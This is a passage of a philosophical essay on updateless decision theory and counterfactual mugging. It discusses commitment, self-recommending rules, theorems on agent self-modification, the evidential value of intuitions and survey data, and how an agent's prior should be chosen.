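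Christiano is right that a person can call it rational to refuse to pay and still build an AI that pays. But he says philosophers haven't thought much about what to build, so the agreement he describes is partly a guess about what they would say. A designer told to "lean updateless" would also still have to work out which kinds of information the AI should ignore.

His practical advice is also easier to accept than paying the mugger. Christiano suggests that people weigh the direct effects of a choice together with the effects of others having expected it. Someone tempted to reveal a secret, for example, should remember that a person known to reveal secrets wouldn't have heard it. This person has already benefited from being trustworthy, because they heard the secret. The traveller in Parfit's Hitchhiker has also already benefited when he reaches the cash machine. A driver rescued him from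 the desert only because the driver foresaw that he would pay $1,000 in town. The agent in the asked branch has received nothing, so a person could follow Christiano's advice in ordinary life and still refuse the mugger.

Abram Demski objects to treating the two questions as separate. He argues that an agent is a collection of parts and decisions that serve common purposes, as a shark's skin helps it glide through water. Good advice to such an agent shouldn't make some of its decisions work against others. If one standard governs its policy and another governs its acts, the agent may have to spend resources restraining itself, as the sophisticated agent does when it buys the device.

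Demski suggests making this precise by counting an agent's decisions as in conflict if some other way of choosing would be better by the preferences held at one decision and no worse by those held at any other. In the offer with the $50 device, paying without the device beats paying with it by $50, both for the agent before the toss and for the agent in the asked branch, so the test rules out buying the device. But suppose the agent in the asked branch cares only about money in that branch. Then refusing is better for that agent, while paying is better for the agent before the toss. Neither option is an improvement for both, so the test permits both refusing and paying without the device. It rules out wasteful self-restraint but doesn't determine how much an agent should care about the other branch.

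Defenders of updateless choice could also give up the word "rational". One of them has tried calling the subject "commitment theory" and leaving decision theory to the philosophers, although he prefers a different framing. On this proposal, everybody should make a single general commitment, as soon as possible, to act from then on in whatever way it would have been good to have committed to. The traveller at the cash machine then pays because of the kind of person he has become, and he can admit that keeping the money would be the rational act. The proposal is meant to avoid claiming that unrealized worlds matter or that choices affect the past, but its author thinks it fails because nobody can avoid such metaphysical questions. Humans would need great willpower to keep the commitment in extreme cases, such as one where keeping it means being burned to death, but a designer could build it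 into an AI from the start.

A critic objects that the proposal gives up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a better account of rationality. For a designer, the more pressing difficulty is working out what the commitment covers, a task the proposal's author assigns to commitment theory. To know what it would have been good to commit to, one has to choose a time for the imagined commitment and the probabilities the agent has at that time, and the change of name doesn't settle either choice.

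### Rules that recommend themselves

A more formal version of the argument concerns whether a decision theory would recommend its own adoption. Brian Skyrms raised this question in 1982, observing that choosing a method for a series of decisions is itself a decision, to which one can apply the method. In Meacham's version, a rule is self-recommending for an agent with given probabilities and utilities if the strategy its followers carry out is among those the rule ranks best.

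Even a good rule can fail this test if an agent expects to forget things, acquire different values or break the rule, because any of these can make the agent prefer a strategy that the rule's followers won't carry out. Meacham sets such agents aside and finds that both standard theories still fail. Causal theory fails in Satan's Apple. Evidential theory fails with the two transparent boxes because, before looking inside, an evidential agent would prefer to be someone who takes only the large box whatever they see. Both theories also fail in counterfactual mugging, because before the toss their followers rank a strategy of paying above what they will actually do.

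Meacham treats this as a reason to look for another theory. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, goes further and argues that no theory that fails the test can be correct. He reasons that decision theories are about choosing means to ends, so one should judge them as means. That requires weighing good performance in one problem against bad performance in another, which is what a decision theory is for. The only way to avoid begging the question against a theory is to use that theory to do the weighing. He also argues that if a correct theory forbade its own use, then using it would be irrational, because its verdicts are correct. Yet it can hardly be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory that is always right.

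Expected utility theory passes Pettigrew's test. Lara Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to risk, fails it, and so do nearly all the theories he examines for agents with imprecise probabilities. But Pettigrew follows the statistician Leonard Savage in assuming that the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent chooses. This assumption excludes predictors who respond to the agent's theory, so the result has little bearing on the mugger's offer.

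Predictors also make the shorter argument less secure. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended causal decision theory, held that a good predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. If they are right, it can be best to adopt a mistaken theory, just as it can be sensible to take a pill that makes one act foolishly in front of a blackmailer. An updateful theorist can then say that the correct theory is sometimes bad to have. Pettigrew finds it obvious that a correct theory can't be bad to have, but that is the point in dispute in cases with predictors.

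Passing the test is weak evidence for a theory. Pettigrew points out that a theory that permits every option also permits itself. The result can also depend on when the test is applied. Before the toss, an updateful theory recommends becoming an agent that pays. In the asked branch, if this is the last offer the agent will face, the same theory recommends that the agent stay as it is, because becoming a payer would now cost $100. An updateless theory recommends itself at both times, since it judges policies by the prior even after the toss.

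### What has been proved

Demski has also looked for conditions under which an updateless agent would not want to change. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that can alter their own future behaviour. In the paper's terms, an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify its behaviour at that other moment. A property "tiles" if this trust preserves it over time. The paper describes its theorems as mathematical sketches.

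The first theorem is about UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory that, as in McAllister's formula, picks the whole policy with the highest expected utility by a prior *p*. Some policies include self-modification, such as a robot rewiring its own circuits with a soldering iron. For each of these, there is a policy with the same outward behaviour but no self-modification, in which the robot only pretends to use the iron and then behaves as if it had rewired itself. The main assumption is fairness, meaning that a policy's value depends only on this outward behaviour. A world that punished agents for being written in a certain programming language would be unfair. Given fairness, the two policies are equally good, so modifying itself can never look strictly better to the agent than choosing the right behaviour directly.

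Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. The agent makes one enormous choice at the start and never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee. They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, which chooses one act at a time. On observing *o*, it picks the act *a* with the highest value of

E*ₚ*[U | the agent does *a* on observing *o*].

An agent that follows this version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It knows the rules and which try it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks that its other press is green with probability *g*, it expects 10*g* dollars from pressing green and 5(1 − *g*) dollars from pressing red. If it puts *g* below one third, it will press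 red, even though always pressing green is the best policy. It would then have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

The second theorem removes the problem by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's acts also looks at least as good when judged separately. Given this assumption and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to the agent believing that its decisions are good.

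Their third theorem replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons. The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, but not which acts it will choose. It expects its best act in one situation to remain best when it considers its choice in another. Each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and can't trigger further modifications. The fairness condition applies to these single changes. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this with knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They consider this a strong assumption and the limits on self-modification severe.

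The theorems make the third step of the commitment argument more precise. They give conditions under which an agent that chooses by policy doesn't need to bind itself, and both standard theories violate these conditions in cases like the mugger's. But every expected value in the theorems is calculated from the same prior *p*. The theorems show that the agent approves of its own way of choosing when it judges by *p*, and they hold even if *p* is absurd.

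Demski and colleagues also show that whether such an agent should act on a given observation can depend on the predictor. In their variant of the mugger's offer, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. The reward is ten times the payment, as it is here. In one version, the predictor asks what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw. The best policy is then to pay only if the coin's probability of landing on the side where the agent is asked to pay is below 10/11. After ten practice tosses that all land on that side, the probability is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. In the other version, the predictor bases the reward on how likely the agent was to pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen. The best policy is then to pay even if all ten practice tosses land on that side.

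The same agent with the same prior should therefore use the practice tosses in one version and disregard them in the other. People in HCH could investigate how the predictor works, as they could any ordinary fact. If they accept the policy standard and have a prior, the question of how updateless an AI should be is partly about the other agents it will meet.

### Where the argument starts

A sophisticated agent that can rewrite itself becomes updateless only about what it hasn't yet learned. Suppose that on Monday it already knows one coin has landed on the asked branch, and it expects a second toss on Tuesday. If it rewrites itself on Monday, it will make itself pay on the second coin and refuse on the first, because committing to pay on the first would now only cost it $100. If it had rewritten itself on Sunday, before either toss, it would have chosen to pay on both. Each version carries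 out the plan that looked best when the agent rewrote itself, so the commitment argument supports both equally.

To justify an agent that pays on every coin, including those that landed before anyone built it, one has to judge policies from a point of view that no actual agent occupied. Meacham considers using the agent's first beliefs as the initial probabilities in his formula, but he finds it arbitrary to prefer these to, say, its last. He is more attracted to the beliefs that an agent ought to have with no evidence, and he mentions those of an ideal subject in the agent's position as a related option. The argument from binding doesn't decide between these options. The usual requirements of consistency don't either, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the standard theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which beliefs are reasonable.

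The people inside HCH can therefore draw only a conditional conclusion. If they judge policies from before the toss, with a prior on which the coin is fair and the predictor is reliable, the AI should pay without needing to be forced. Someone whose prior gives a 95% probability to the branch where the AI is asked to pay would calculate 0.05 × $1,000 − 0.95 × $100 = −$45 for the same policy and build an AI that refuses. Both AIs could stick to all their plans and approve of their own decision rules, so consistency alone would give neither a reason to adopt the other's prior.

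## Intuitions about imagined cases as evidence

Many different agents are consistent, so people who argue about updatelessness usually turn to examples. They describe a situation, ask what the agent should do, and count it against a theory if the theory's answer seems wrong. Philosophers call this the method of cases. Nesov used it when he introduced counterfactual mugging.

A single verdict about an imagined case rarely settles whether a theory is right, because someone who finds the theory convincing can conclude that the verdict was mistaken. Nelson Goodman described how people resolve such conflicts over rules of inference, and John Rawls later applied the idea to justice and named it reflective equilibrium. A person starts with general principles and verdicts about examples. Where the two conflict, they give up whichever seems less secure, and they continue until the remaining principles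 and verdicts are consistent.

Suppose someone believes that an agent should always choose what is best given everything it knows, but also feels that it should pay the mugger. If they are surer of the principle, they will dismiss the feeling as mistaken; otherwise they will look for a new principle. Either way they can end up with coherent views, so coherence can't show whether they chose correctly. Intuitions about cases therefore have to count as some evidence apart from how well they fit with principles, and it would be a bad sign if they changed with details that shouldn't matter.

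### The same coin every week

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case that makes the verdict to pay harder to accept. The predictor asks for $100 and the agent pays. A week later the predictor asks again, explaining that it is relying on the same coin toss. In the third week the agent asks how long this will continue, and the predictor says forever. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 in every week for which its simulation of the agent paid.

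| Weeks of paying | Paid in the asked branch | Received in the reward branch | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $49,500 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $495,000 |
| 520 | $52,000 | $5,200,000 | $2,574,000 |

The reward is always 100 times the payment, so an updateless agent that thinks the first payment is a good deal should think the same of the five-hundredth. By its prior, the best policy is to pay forever. Demski suspects that many readers will feel differently. In the first few weeks the other branch may seem very real to them, but by the hundredth week they may feel foolish for giving up so much for a world that never existed. He suggests that anyone who would still pay happily imagine a digit of pi in place of the coin. His prediction about readers is easy to believe, but he has no survey to support it.

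News about the coin can't explain why the agent stops paying, because the agent has known since the first week how the coin landed. The agent has also known since the third week that the requests would never stop. With these stakes and a perfect predictor, paying is better whenever *L*, the weight on the unrealized branch, is above 0.01. So if someone who values every dollar equally pays in week one and refuses in week 100, their *L* has fallen from above 0.01 to below it, although they have learned nothing relevant in between.

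They could dismiss the early verdict as enthusiasm for a clever puzzle, or the late one as weariness. They could also keep both and let *L* depend on how long ago the agent learned the fact in question. Demski takes this last option seriously. He considers, but doesn't fully endorse, a principle called Eventual Learning, under which an agent eventually acts on everything it has learned and so stops paying. He also suggests treating the branches as parties to a bargain, who might agree to give up $100 for $10,000 once but not an unlimited number of times. As he admits, this is only a sketch, and the paying branch gets nothing from the deal unless it is part of a larger bargain.

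Readers' willingness to pay may fade for a simpler reason. Demski asks them to assume that every dollar is worth the same to the agent, which is hard to imagine. Suppose someone has $20,000, has no other income or expenses, gets the same benefit from each doubling of their wealth, and gives the other branch full weight (*L* = 1). In week 100, paying would take them from $10,100 to $10,000 and their counterpart in the reward branch from $1,010,000 to $1,020,000. In proportion to what each of them has, the loss is now slightly bigger than the gain, so the best policy by this person's own prior is to pay 99 times and then stop. A reader whose willingness fades could therefore be fully updateless but unable to imagine that a dollar is worth as much to a millionaire as to a poorer person.

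Demski's case is still a better test than a long series of separate tosses, which would soon bring payers real winnings. To find out whether the fading has anything to do with *L*, one would have to ask again with stakes that don't lose value as they accumulate, perhaps the lives of strangers.

### A bomb in plain view

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues against the updateless verdict with a more gruesome example. The agent is the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will slowly burn them to death if they take it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box they would choose. Her rule was to put a bomb in the left box if she expected them to take the right one, and nothing in it otherwise. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases.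 She left a note saying that she put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one.

| Policy | If the predictor is right | If she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | No bomb, nothing to pay | Death |
| Take the right box | Pay $100 | Pay $100 |

Functional decision theory recommends the left box. Under the prior, an agent with that policy almost certainly saves $100 and has a one in 10²⁴ chance of dying. The policy is better unless the agent considers death worse than losing $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴), which is far more money than exists. But the agent can see the bomb, and causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying the $100. The example therefore tests updatelessness separately from the older dispute between those two theories.

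MacAskill concludes that functional decision theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible theory must respect this principle, and that it could be restated for agents who are only almost certain. Paying the mugger also violates it, so the principle is no more neutral than a rule that sets *L* to zero. The example is meant to make people accept the principle anyway, by showing how terrible the results of violating it can be.

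Defenders of the updateless verdict say that MacAskill objects to a good gamble only because it can be lost. People run a greater risk of death whenever they cross a road, and nobody calls crossing irrational because some pedestrian was hit. Defenders also point out that the example depends on the predictor sometimes erring, since otherwise an agent who would take the left box could never find a bomb in it. Critics answer that the agent has already lost the gamble and can still avoid the bomb by paying $100. Both sides understand the story, but they again disagree about whether to judge the choice from before or after the agent learns the outcome.

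The reaction to the example is hard to interpret, partly because MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If it sees a bomb, functional decision theory gives the verdict he describes. But if it sees an empty left box, the best policy, which an updateless agent follows, is to take the left box when it is empty and pay for the right box when the left one holds a bomb. The predictor then nearly always foresees a choice of the left box and leaves it empty, and on the rare occasions when she errs, the agent loses only $100.

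The other feature is the error rate, which nobody could really believe. Suppose a person thinks, before they see the boxes, that there is one chance in a thousand that the predictor only guesses at random. A policy of taking the left box then carries a risk of death of at least 1 in 2,000. To run that risk for $100, they would have to value their life at less than $200,000. An updateless person with this modest doubt should therefore take the right box, and a reader who recoils from the left one may just not believe the stated error rate. Lowering the stakes would help to check this. Suppose the left box took $1,000 from the agent instead of killing them, and the predictor erred once in a hundred cases. The policy of taking the left box would then cost $10 on average, against $100 for the right box. Somebody who still rejects the left box probably does so because they can see that it will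 cost them $1,000.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the updateless verdict in a case of blackmail. He imagines someone who is being blackmailed and can avoid ruin by paying one dollar, once. Functional decision theory tells them not to pay, because people who don't pay are rarely blackmailed. But this person is already being blackmailed, and nothing they do can change that. Schwarz calls recommendations of this kind "insane", but he adds that this isn't much of an objection. The theory's supporters think paying is irrational, and he says neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

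A reader of Schwarz's post passed on a reply from another forum that the person being blackmailed might exist only in the blackmailer's reasoning, in which case refusing would prevent the real blackmail. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. If the blackmailer runs detailed simulations, Schwarz's confidence may be misplaced, for the reasons that apply to a simulated agent in the mugger's case. But if the blackmailer judges people by their record, Schwarz is right that he is real, and the reply gives him no reason to refuse.

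### How people and language models answer

Most of the data on such verdicts come from Newcomb's problem in its usual form, with $1,000 on offer and perhaps $1 million in a closed box. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) present a 2020 survey that asked philosophers 100 questions. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 31.19% of those who answered the question about Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards taking one box, 39.03% towards taking both, and 30.81% gave some other answer. The shares total more than 100% because people could choose several answers. These figures cover 1,071 philosophers. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough.

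Specialists are less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post that breaks the answers down by field, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists favored two boxes and 21% favored one. They may have seen something that others miss. But the survey can't separate that explanation from two others: causal decision theory is a standard part of their training, and people who found its verdict absurd may have been less likely to stay in the field.

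People without philosophical training used to favour one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the earlier figures and adds two experiments, in which participants chose whether to accept $1,000 or refuse it, which is equivalent to taking one box.

| Group | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 89.5% | 10.5% |
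| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| New experiment 1 | 99 | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| New experiment 2 | 92 | 33.7% | 66.3% |

The two new experiments used the same story, except that participants in the second also read that the predicting machine had collected its information before they came on the show. They then answered four comprehension questions instead of two, so they had to work out what they would get if the machine was wrong as well as if it was right. The researchers also recruited them through a different website. A majority chose one box in the first experiment and two boxes in the second.

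The researchers suspect that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, and so feel that refusing the $1,000 will put the million in their account. They think that considering the machine's possible mistakes dispels this feeling by making it clear that the money is either already there or not. They believe the extra questions mattered more than the extra sentence, since Shafir and Tversky had included similar wording and still found that most people chose one box. This is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it because the researchers made all three changes at once. In both experiments they also excluded about 71% of recruits, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, and the harder questions in the second may have left a different kind of person in its sample.

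People who agree with a theory's verdict may not share its reasons. Causal decision theorists generally say that someone should take both boxes but be pleased to learn that they had taken only one, since that would mean they were probably rich. Of the 61 people who chose both boxes in the second experiment, 56 said they would rather learn that they had chosen both. So it would be risky to count their choices as support for causal decision theory.

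Neither the survey nor these experiments included counterfactual mugging, and people's answers to Newcomb's problem are little guide to how they would judge it. In Newcomb's problem the box is closed, so an updateless agent has no observation to set aside. An evidential decision theorist takes one box but still refuses to pay the mugger. The results are useful here mainly as a warning that intuitions about the mugger's offer may also depend on how it is presented. Newcomb's problem is simpler and much better known, yet small changes in its presentation were followed by a swing of 51 percentage points in the answers.

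Researchers have also begun putting such problems to language models. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) credit Oesterheld and colleagues with first establishing that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory more. They also quote Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found the same correlation.

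Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar.

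These models can't settle the matter any better than people can. Their answers, like people's, depend on wording, and they concern the choice between causal and evidential theory, which is separate from updatelessness. Greater capability doesn't settle that choice either, since most human specialists take both boxes, as causal theory recommends, while the more capable models lean the other way. If several models did agree about the mugger, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed, because developers train them on overlapping text.

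### Whether strange cases are to blame

The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks we should expect unstable verdicts from the examples philosophers use. These examples tend to be unusual and often separate things that go together in everyday life. People have learned to judge ordinary situations, where they can discover their mistakes, and that practice may not help with a situation nobody has ever been in. Machery concludes that philosophers should often suspend judgment about such cases. Counterfactual mugging fits his description well. Normally, a person who pays for something can expect to get it, or at least to find out that they were cheated. A person who pays in counterfactual mugging knows that they will get nothing, that nobody has cheated them, and that paying was still part of the best plan.

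Peter van Inwagen raises a similar worry about claims of what is possible. He compares our sense of possibility with judging distance by eye, which works well enough across a field but not for the Moon. Knowing that a table could have stood elsewhere in the room doesn't mean we can tell whether something far removed from experience could exist. This worry applies to Bomb, where an agent who takes the left box has to picture an event with a probability of one in 10²⁴. It applies less to the mugger's offer, because a coin that landed one way could easily have landed the other. The perfect predictor in that case is far removed from experience, but an accuracy just above 55% is enough for a fully updateless agent, and people routinely predict each other better than that.

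Timothy Williamson defends thought experiments by arguing that philosophers judge imaginary cases with an ability people use every day. Someone who watches a rock roll down a mountain into a bush can often tell that it would have reached the lake if the bush hadn't been there. They imagine the slope without the bush and use their general knowledge of rocks and slopes to work out where the rock would have gone. This ability is fallible, but someone who rejected it altogether would have to give up a great deal of everyday knowledge.

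Williamson has the stronger case about knowledge of unrealized events. People can know what would have happened if a coin had landed differently, and the updateless argument relies on such knowledge. Nobody contests that part of the argument. Refusers deny only that this knowledge gives them a reason to hand over $100 now. An observer who imagines the rock's path to the lake can learn where it would have gone, but not how much it should matter to them that it would have got there. A defence of imagination as a source of knowledge therefore leaves *L* unchanged.

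Machery's criticism can reach further, since it covers verdicts about what to do as well as claims about what would happen. It also suggests a remedy, which is to look for familiar cases with the same structure. One is Alice's card game from *Embedded Agency*, where hiding a low card helps only in the deal she didn't get. Many card players would hide a low card at least sometimes, and they have plenty of experience doing so. But they usually expect another hand, and a reputation for showing low cards would lose them money later. So the familiar case brings back the ordinary kind of reason to pay that Nesov took care to remove.

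### Where the verdicts might come from

Perhaps people feel drawn to pay the mugger only because they are used to dealing with the same people again. In everyday life, people who back out of bargains that have turned against them soon find that nobody will bargain with them. Someone who has learned this, or inherited a disposition that reflects it, might feel that they ought to pay even when the story says they will never meet the mugger again. This is a debunking argument, which explains a belief by a process that would have produced it whether or not it was true.

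Demski's repeated case gives this explanation some support. If people pay out of a habit suited to repeated dealings, they should lose patience with a partner who takes their money every week and never gives anything back, and he expects that they will. But limited savings or a weight that fades with time would also explain this. An experiment that varied the setting could test the explanation better. If the habit is responsible, people should be less willing to make even the first payment when they are told that nobody will know about it and that the predictor is leaving for good, and more willing when the same offer comes from a neighbour. If those details made no difference, reputation would be a poor explanation.

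Demski notes that writers often add that the predictor has made such offers for many years and has never been wrong, partly to get the audience in the mood. Although the official problem already says that the predictor is reliable, Demski treats this history as more than padding, because a real agent would need something like it to know what problem it was facing. A long public record makes the story more believable, but it also brings to mind a world in which people deal with each other repeatedly, so it may strengthen the habit that the story is supposed to exclude.

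Schwarz offers a different explanation for verdicts that look updateless. Situations like blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma have probably come up throughout human history, and people who gave in to every threat would have done badly. Evolution could have solved this by changing what people want rather than how they decide. A proud man would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer, so refusing is the better act for him even after the threat. Someone who cares about a fellow prisoner as much as about herself has an ordinary reason to stay silent. Pride and sympathy may influence readers' verdicts on these cases, even though the stated payoffs leave them out. This explains refusing blackmail better than it explains paying the mugger, because the mugging case involves no threat to offend anyone's pride and no other person to help.

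The intuition that one should refuse the mugger is just as easy to debunk. In real life, a stranger who asks for $100 because of a prize one would have won in other circumstances is almost certainly a swindler, and people who have learned to distrust such strangers will want to refuse even if he is honest in the story. The loss is also easier to picture than the prize, because the agent hands over the $100 but encounters the prize only in a calculation.

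Another plausible reason people refuse the mugger's offer is that they generally stop caring about things that are over. A version of this explanation has been tested only in the experiments on non-philosophers, which used Newcomb's problem and found no support for it. The researchers measured whether participants preferred pleasures to lie in the future and pains in the past, and expected this bias to be more common among those who took both boxes. In the second experiment, 37.7% of the people who took both boxes had the bias, compared with 41.9% of those who took one. The first experiment found no association either. Each experiment had fewer than 100 participants, so a weak connection could have gone unnoticed, and the mugger's offer might produce a different result.

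If both debunking arguments work, intuition gives little support to either verdict. Refusing doesn't win by default, because that verdict also has a doubtful origin. An ordinary origin doesn't show that a verdict is wrong, either. People might have learned from bargaining to keep to good policies, before any philosopher asked whether the lesson holds when reputation is removed. Refusers think the lesson always depended on reputation, while updateless theorists think reputation was one case of a more general truth. No one can tell whether the habit is wrongly applied when it leads someone to pay the mugger without already knowing whether the agent should pay.

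### Reports of fact and expressions of value

These arguments treat an intuition like an instrument reading, which may or may not be accurate. That is appropriate when the intuition is about a fact, such as whether the coin is biased, whether the predictor is lying, or whether a person's choice will somehow put money in a box. Each of these questions has a right answer, and a feeling that changes with irrelevant details is a poor guide to it.

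If *L* measures how much someone cares about a branch that didn't happen, a verdict on the mugger's offer may instead express a value. Learning where a value came from doesn't refute it. Parents who learn that evolution gave them their love for their children have no reason to love them less. Similarly, someone who says "I don't care about money in a world that isn't real" may be right about themselves, whatever made them that way. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. We would expect this if the two sides care about different things, but also if there were a fact that nobody knew how to establish, so the admission doesn't decide between these readings.

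Any actual verdict mixes the two kinds of intuition, but they can be partly separated. In the experiments on Newcomb's problem, many people may have taken one box because they tacitly believed that their choice affected the money. If so, their verdict reveals little about their values, because it rested on a mistake about the story. Someone who rejects the left box in Bomb because they doubt the error rate is also making a judgment of fact. An interviewer could ask people what would happen in every branch before asking what the agent should do, then repeat the question with different stakes to see how many give the same answer. People who understand the case, believe its premises and still refuse give some evidence that they place little weight on the other branch.

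That evidence is only about them, and someone else who passes the same checks may keep paying. A changing answer is also a sign of unreliability when an intuition concerns a fact, but when it concerns a value, the person may be undecided or their values may really change over time. Someone who pays in Demski's first week and refuses in the hundredth, for reasons unrelated to their savings, might be making a mistake in one of those weeks. They might also care less about how a coin could have landed as more time passes since the toss. A designer who wanted to build an AI on this person's values would then get different instructions depending on which week the designer asked.

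## Which prior the policy should be judged from

In a textbook decision problem, the author supplies the probabilities. In Nesov's story, the coin is fair and the predictor is honest, and anyone who applies a decision theory to the story assumes that the agent's prior agrees. Even this takes some interpretation, as Abram Demski notes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. The story opens after the coin has landed, so taken literally it describes an agent that assigns probability 1 to the branch in which it is asked. Readers have to infer a prior that assigns that branch a probability of one half to get the $450.

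A real agent has to use its own prior. Demski says the textbook verdict applies to such an agent only if it has already learned a fair amount about the world, has good evidence that it now faces the mugger's offer, and has nothing else in its prior that would sway it. Updateful agents can mostly ignore other worlds, because they lower the probability of any world that doesn't fit their evidence. An updateless agent keeps the original weight of any world in its prior that responds to its policy, however much evidence it has since gathered against that world.

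### Lizard World

Demski's example is a prior that gives some weight to a planet called Lizard World. The lizards there value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward an agent whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory. An agent that refuses to pay the mugger on Earth in order to please the lizards is acting for the sake of a world it knows it isn't in, which isn't updateful, so the lizards make an exception for behaviour motivated by their own reward.

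Let *e* be the prior probability of Lizard World, 1 − *e* the probability of Earth, and *R* the lizards' reward. A policy of paying the mugger on Earth is worth (1 − *e*) · $450, and a policy of refusing is worth *e* · *R*. So an updateless agent refuses when

*e* · *R* > (1 − *e*) · $450.

If *e* is 0.5, any reward above $450 is enough. If *e* is 0.000001, the lizards have to offer about $450 million.

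Evidence could make a difference as large as the gap between these two figures. Suppose the agent starts with *e* at 0.5 and then makes observations on Earth that are a million times more probable there than on Lizard World. If it revised its prior on those observations, *e* would fall to about one in a million, and it would pay the mugger unless the lizards offered about $450 million. An updateless agent that made the same observations would bet heavily that it is on Earth, but it would still refuse to pay if the reward on Lizard World were $451.

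It therefore acts as an updateful agent would, though for a very different reason. The agent that pays updates on the evidence about its planet and ignores only the evidence about the coin. Advocates of paying can't dismiss the lizards as unreal, since the reward branch is unreal too. They have to explain why the prior should give a probability of one half to the other side of the coin and almost zero to the lizards.

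One could choose a prior with a tiny *e*, but agents need broad priors to learn, because ordinary updating cannot raise a probability of zero. A common choice is the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to those with shorter programs. It inevitably includes some very odd worlds. An updateful agent can start with such a prior and give these worlds less weight as evidence counts against them, but an updateless agent may keep basing its actions on them.

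Odd worlds that reward refusal and those that reward payment would offset each other enough to protect the $450 only if their totals of probability times reward matched to within about $450, and a broad prior doesn't ensure this. A ceiling on utility helps more. If nothing could be worth more than $1 million to the agent, Lizard World couldn't change the agent's choice with *e* below about 0.00045. But many worlds, each improbable, could together still change it if they happened to reward the same behaviour.

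Demski and colleagues describe when a broad prior does no harm. The expected utility of an act can be split by what the agent might observe, *o*:

E[U | act] = Σ *p*(*o* | act) · E[U | act, *o*].

If an act in one branch has a negligible effect on the probabilities of other branches and on how well things go in them, an updateless agent will act in that branch as if it had updated. In the Lizard World case, what the agent would do on Earth changes how well things go in Lizard World by *R*. Whether an updateless agent learns from experience therefore depends on how many such links between branches its prior contains.

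### Two ways to make an updateless agent learn

Demski proposes two conditions that would make such an agent eventually take its evidence into account. Let P₀ be its original prior and Pₙ the result of updating P₀ on its first *n* observations. An agent satisfies Learning-UDT if, for every *n*, there is a time after which all its decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ. It satisfies Eventual Learning if at time *t* it follows the updateless policy for the prior P_f(t), where *f*(*t*) grows without limit. An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning may take a long time to use a piece of evidence, but it can't ignore any piece forever.

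Suppose the lag function is *f*(*t*) = *t*/10, rounded down, and the agent makes one observation a week. In week 100 the agent judges policies by what it knew in week 10. If the mugger tosses a new coin every week, that knowledge doesn't include the latest toss, so the agent pays. If the mugger keeps using the first week's toss, the agent pays for nine weeks and refuses from the tenth.

The lizards also eventually stop affecting the agent's choice. Suppose *e* starts at 0.5, the reward is $10 million, and each week on Earth brings evidence ten times more probable on Earth than on Lizard World. With four weeks of evidence, *e* · *R* is about $1,000, which still outweighs the mugger's $450. With five weeks, it is about $100. The agent adopts its week-5 beliefs in week 50, and from then on it pays on fresh coins.

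Learning-UDT requires more of the prior. Since *n* can be 0, the agent must eventually do what is best under its original prior and under every updated version, so the same actions must eventually be best under all of them. This is impossible when endless requests depend on one coin, because paying forever is best under P₀, while refusing is best under a prior updated on the coin. An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning resolves the conflict by no longer doing what is best under P₀. An agent that keeps the classic updateless rule can satisfy Learning-UDT only if its prior limits how much one branch can keep depending on another.

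Neither condition sets how quickly the agent should learn. Eventual Learning even permits *f*(*t*) = *t*, which makes the agent fully updateful. Demski wants a slower rate, so that the agent learns to pay when each offer has its own coin, but he doesn't derive one.

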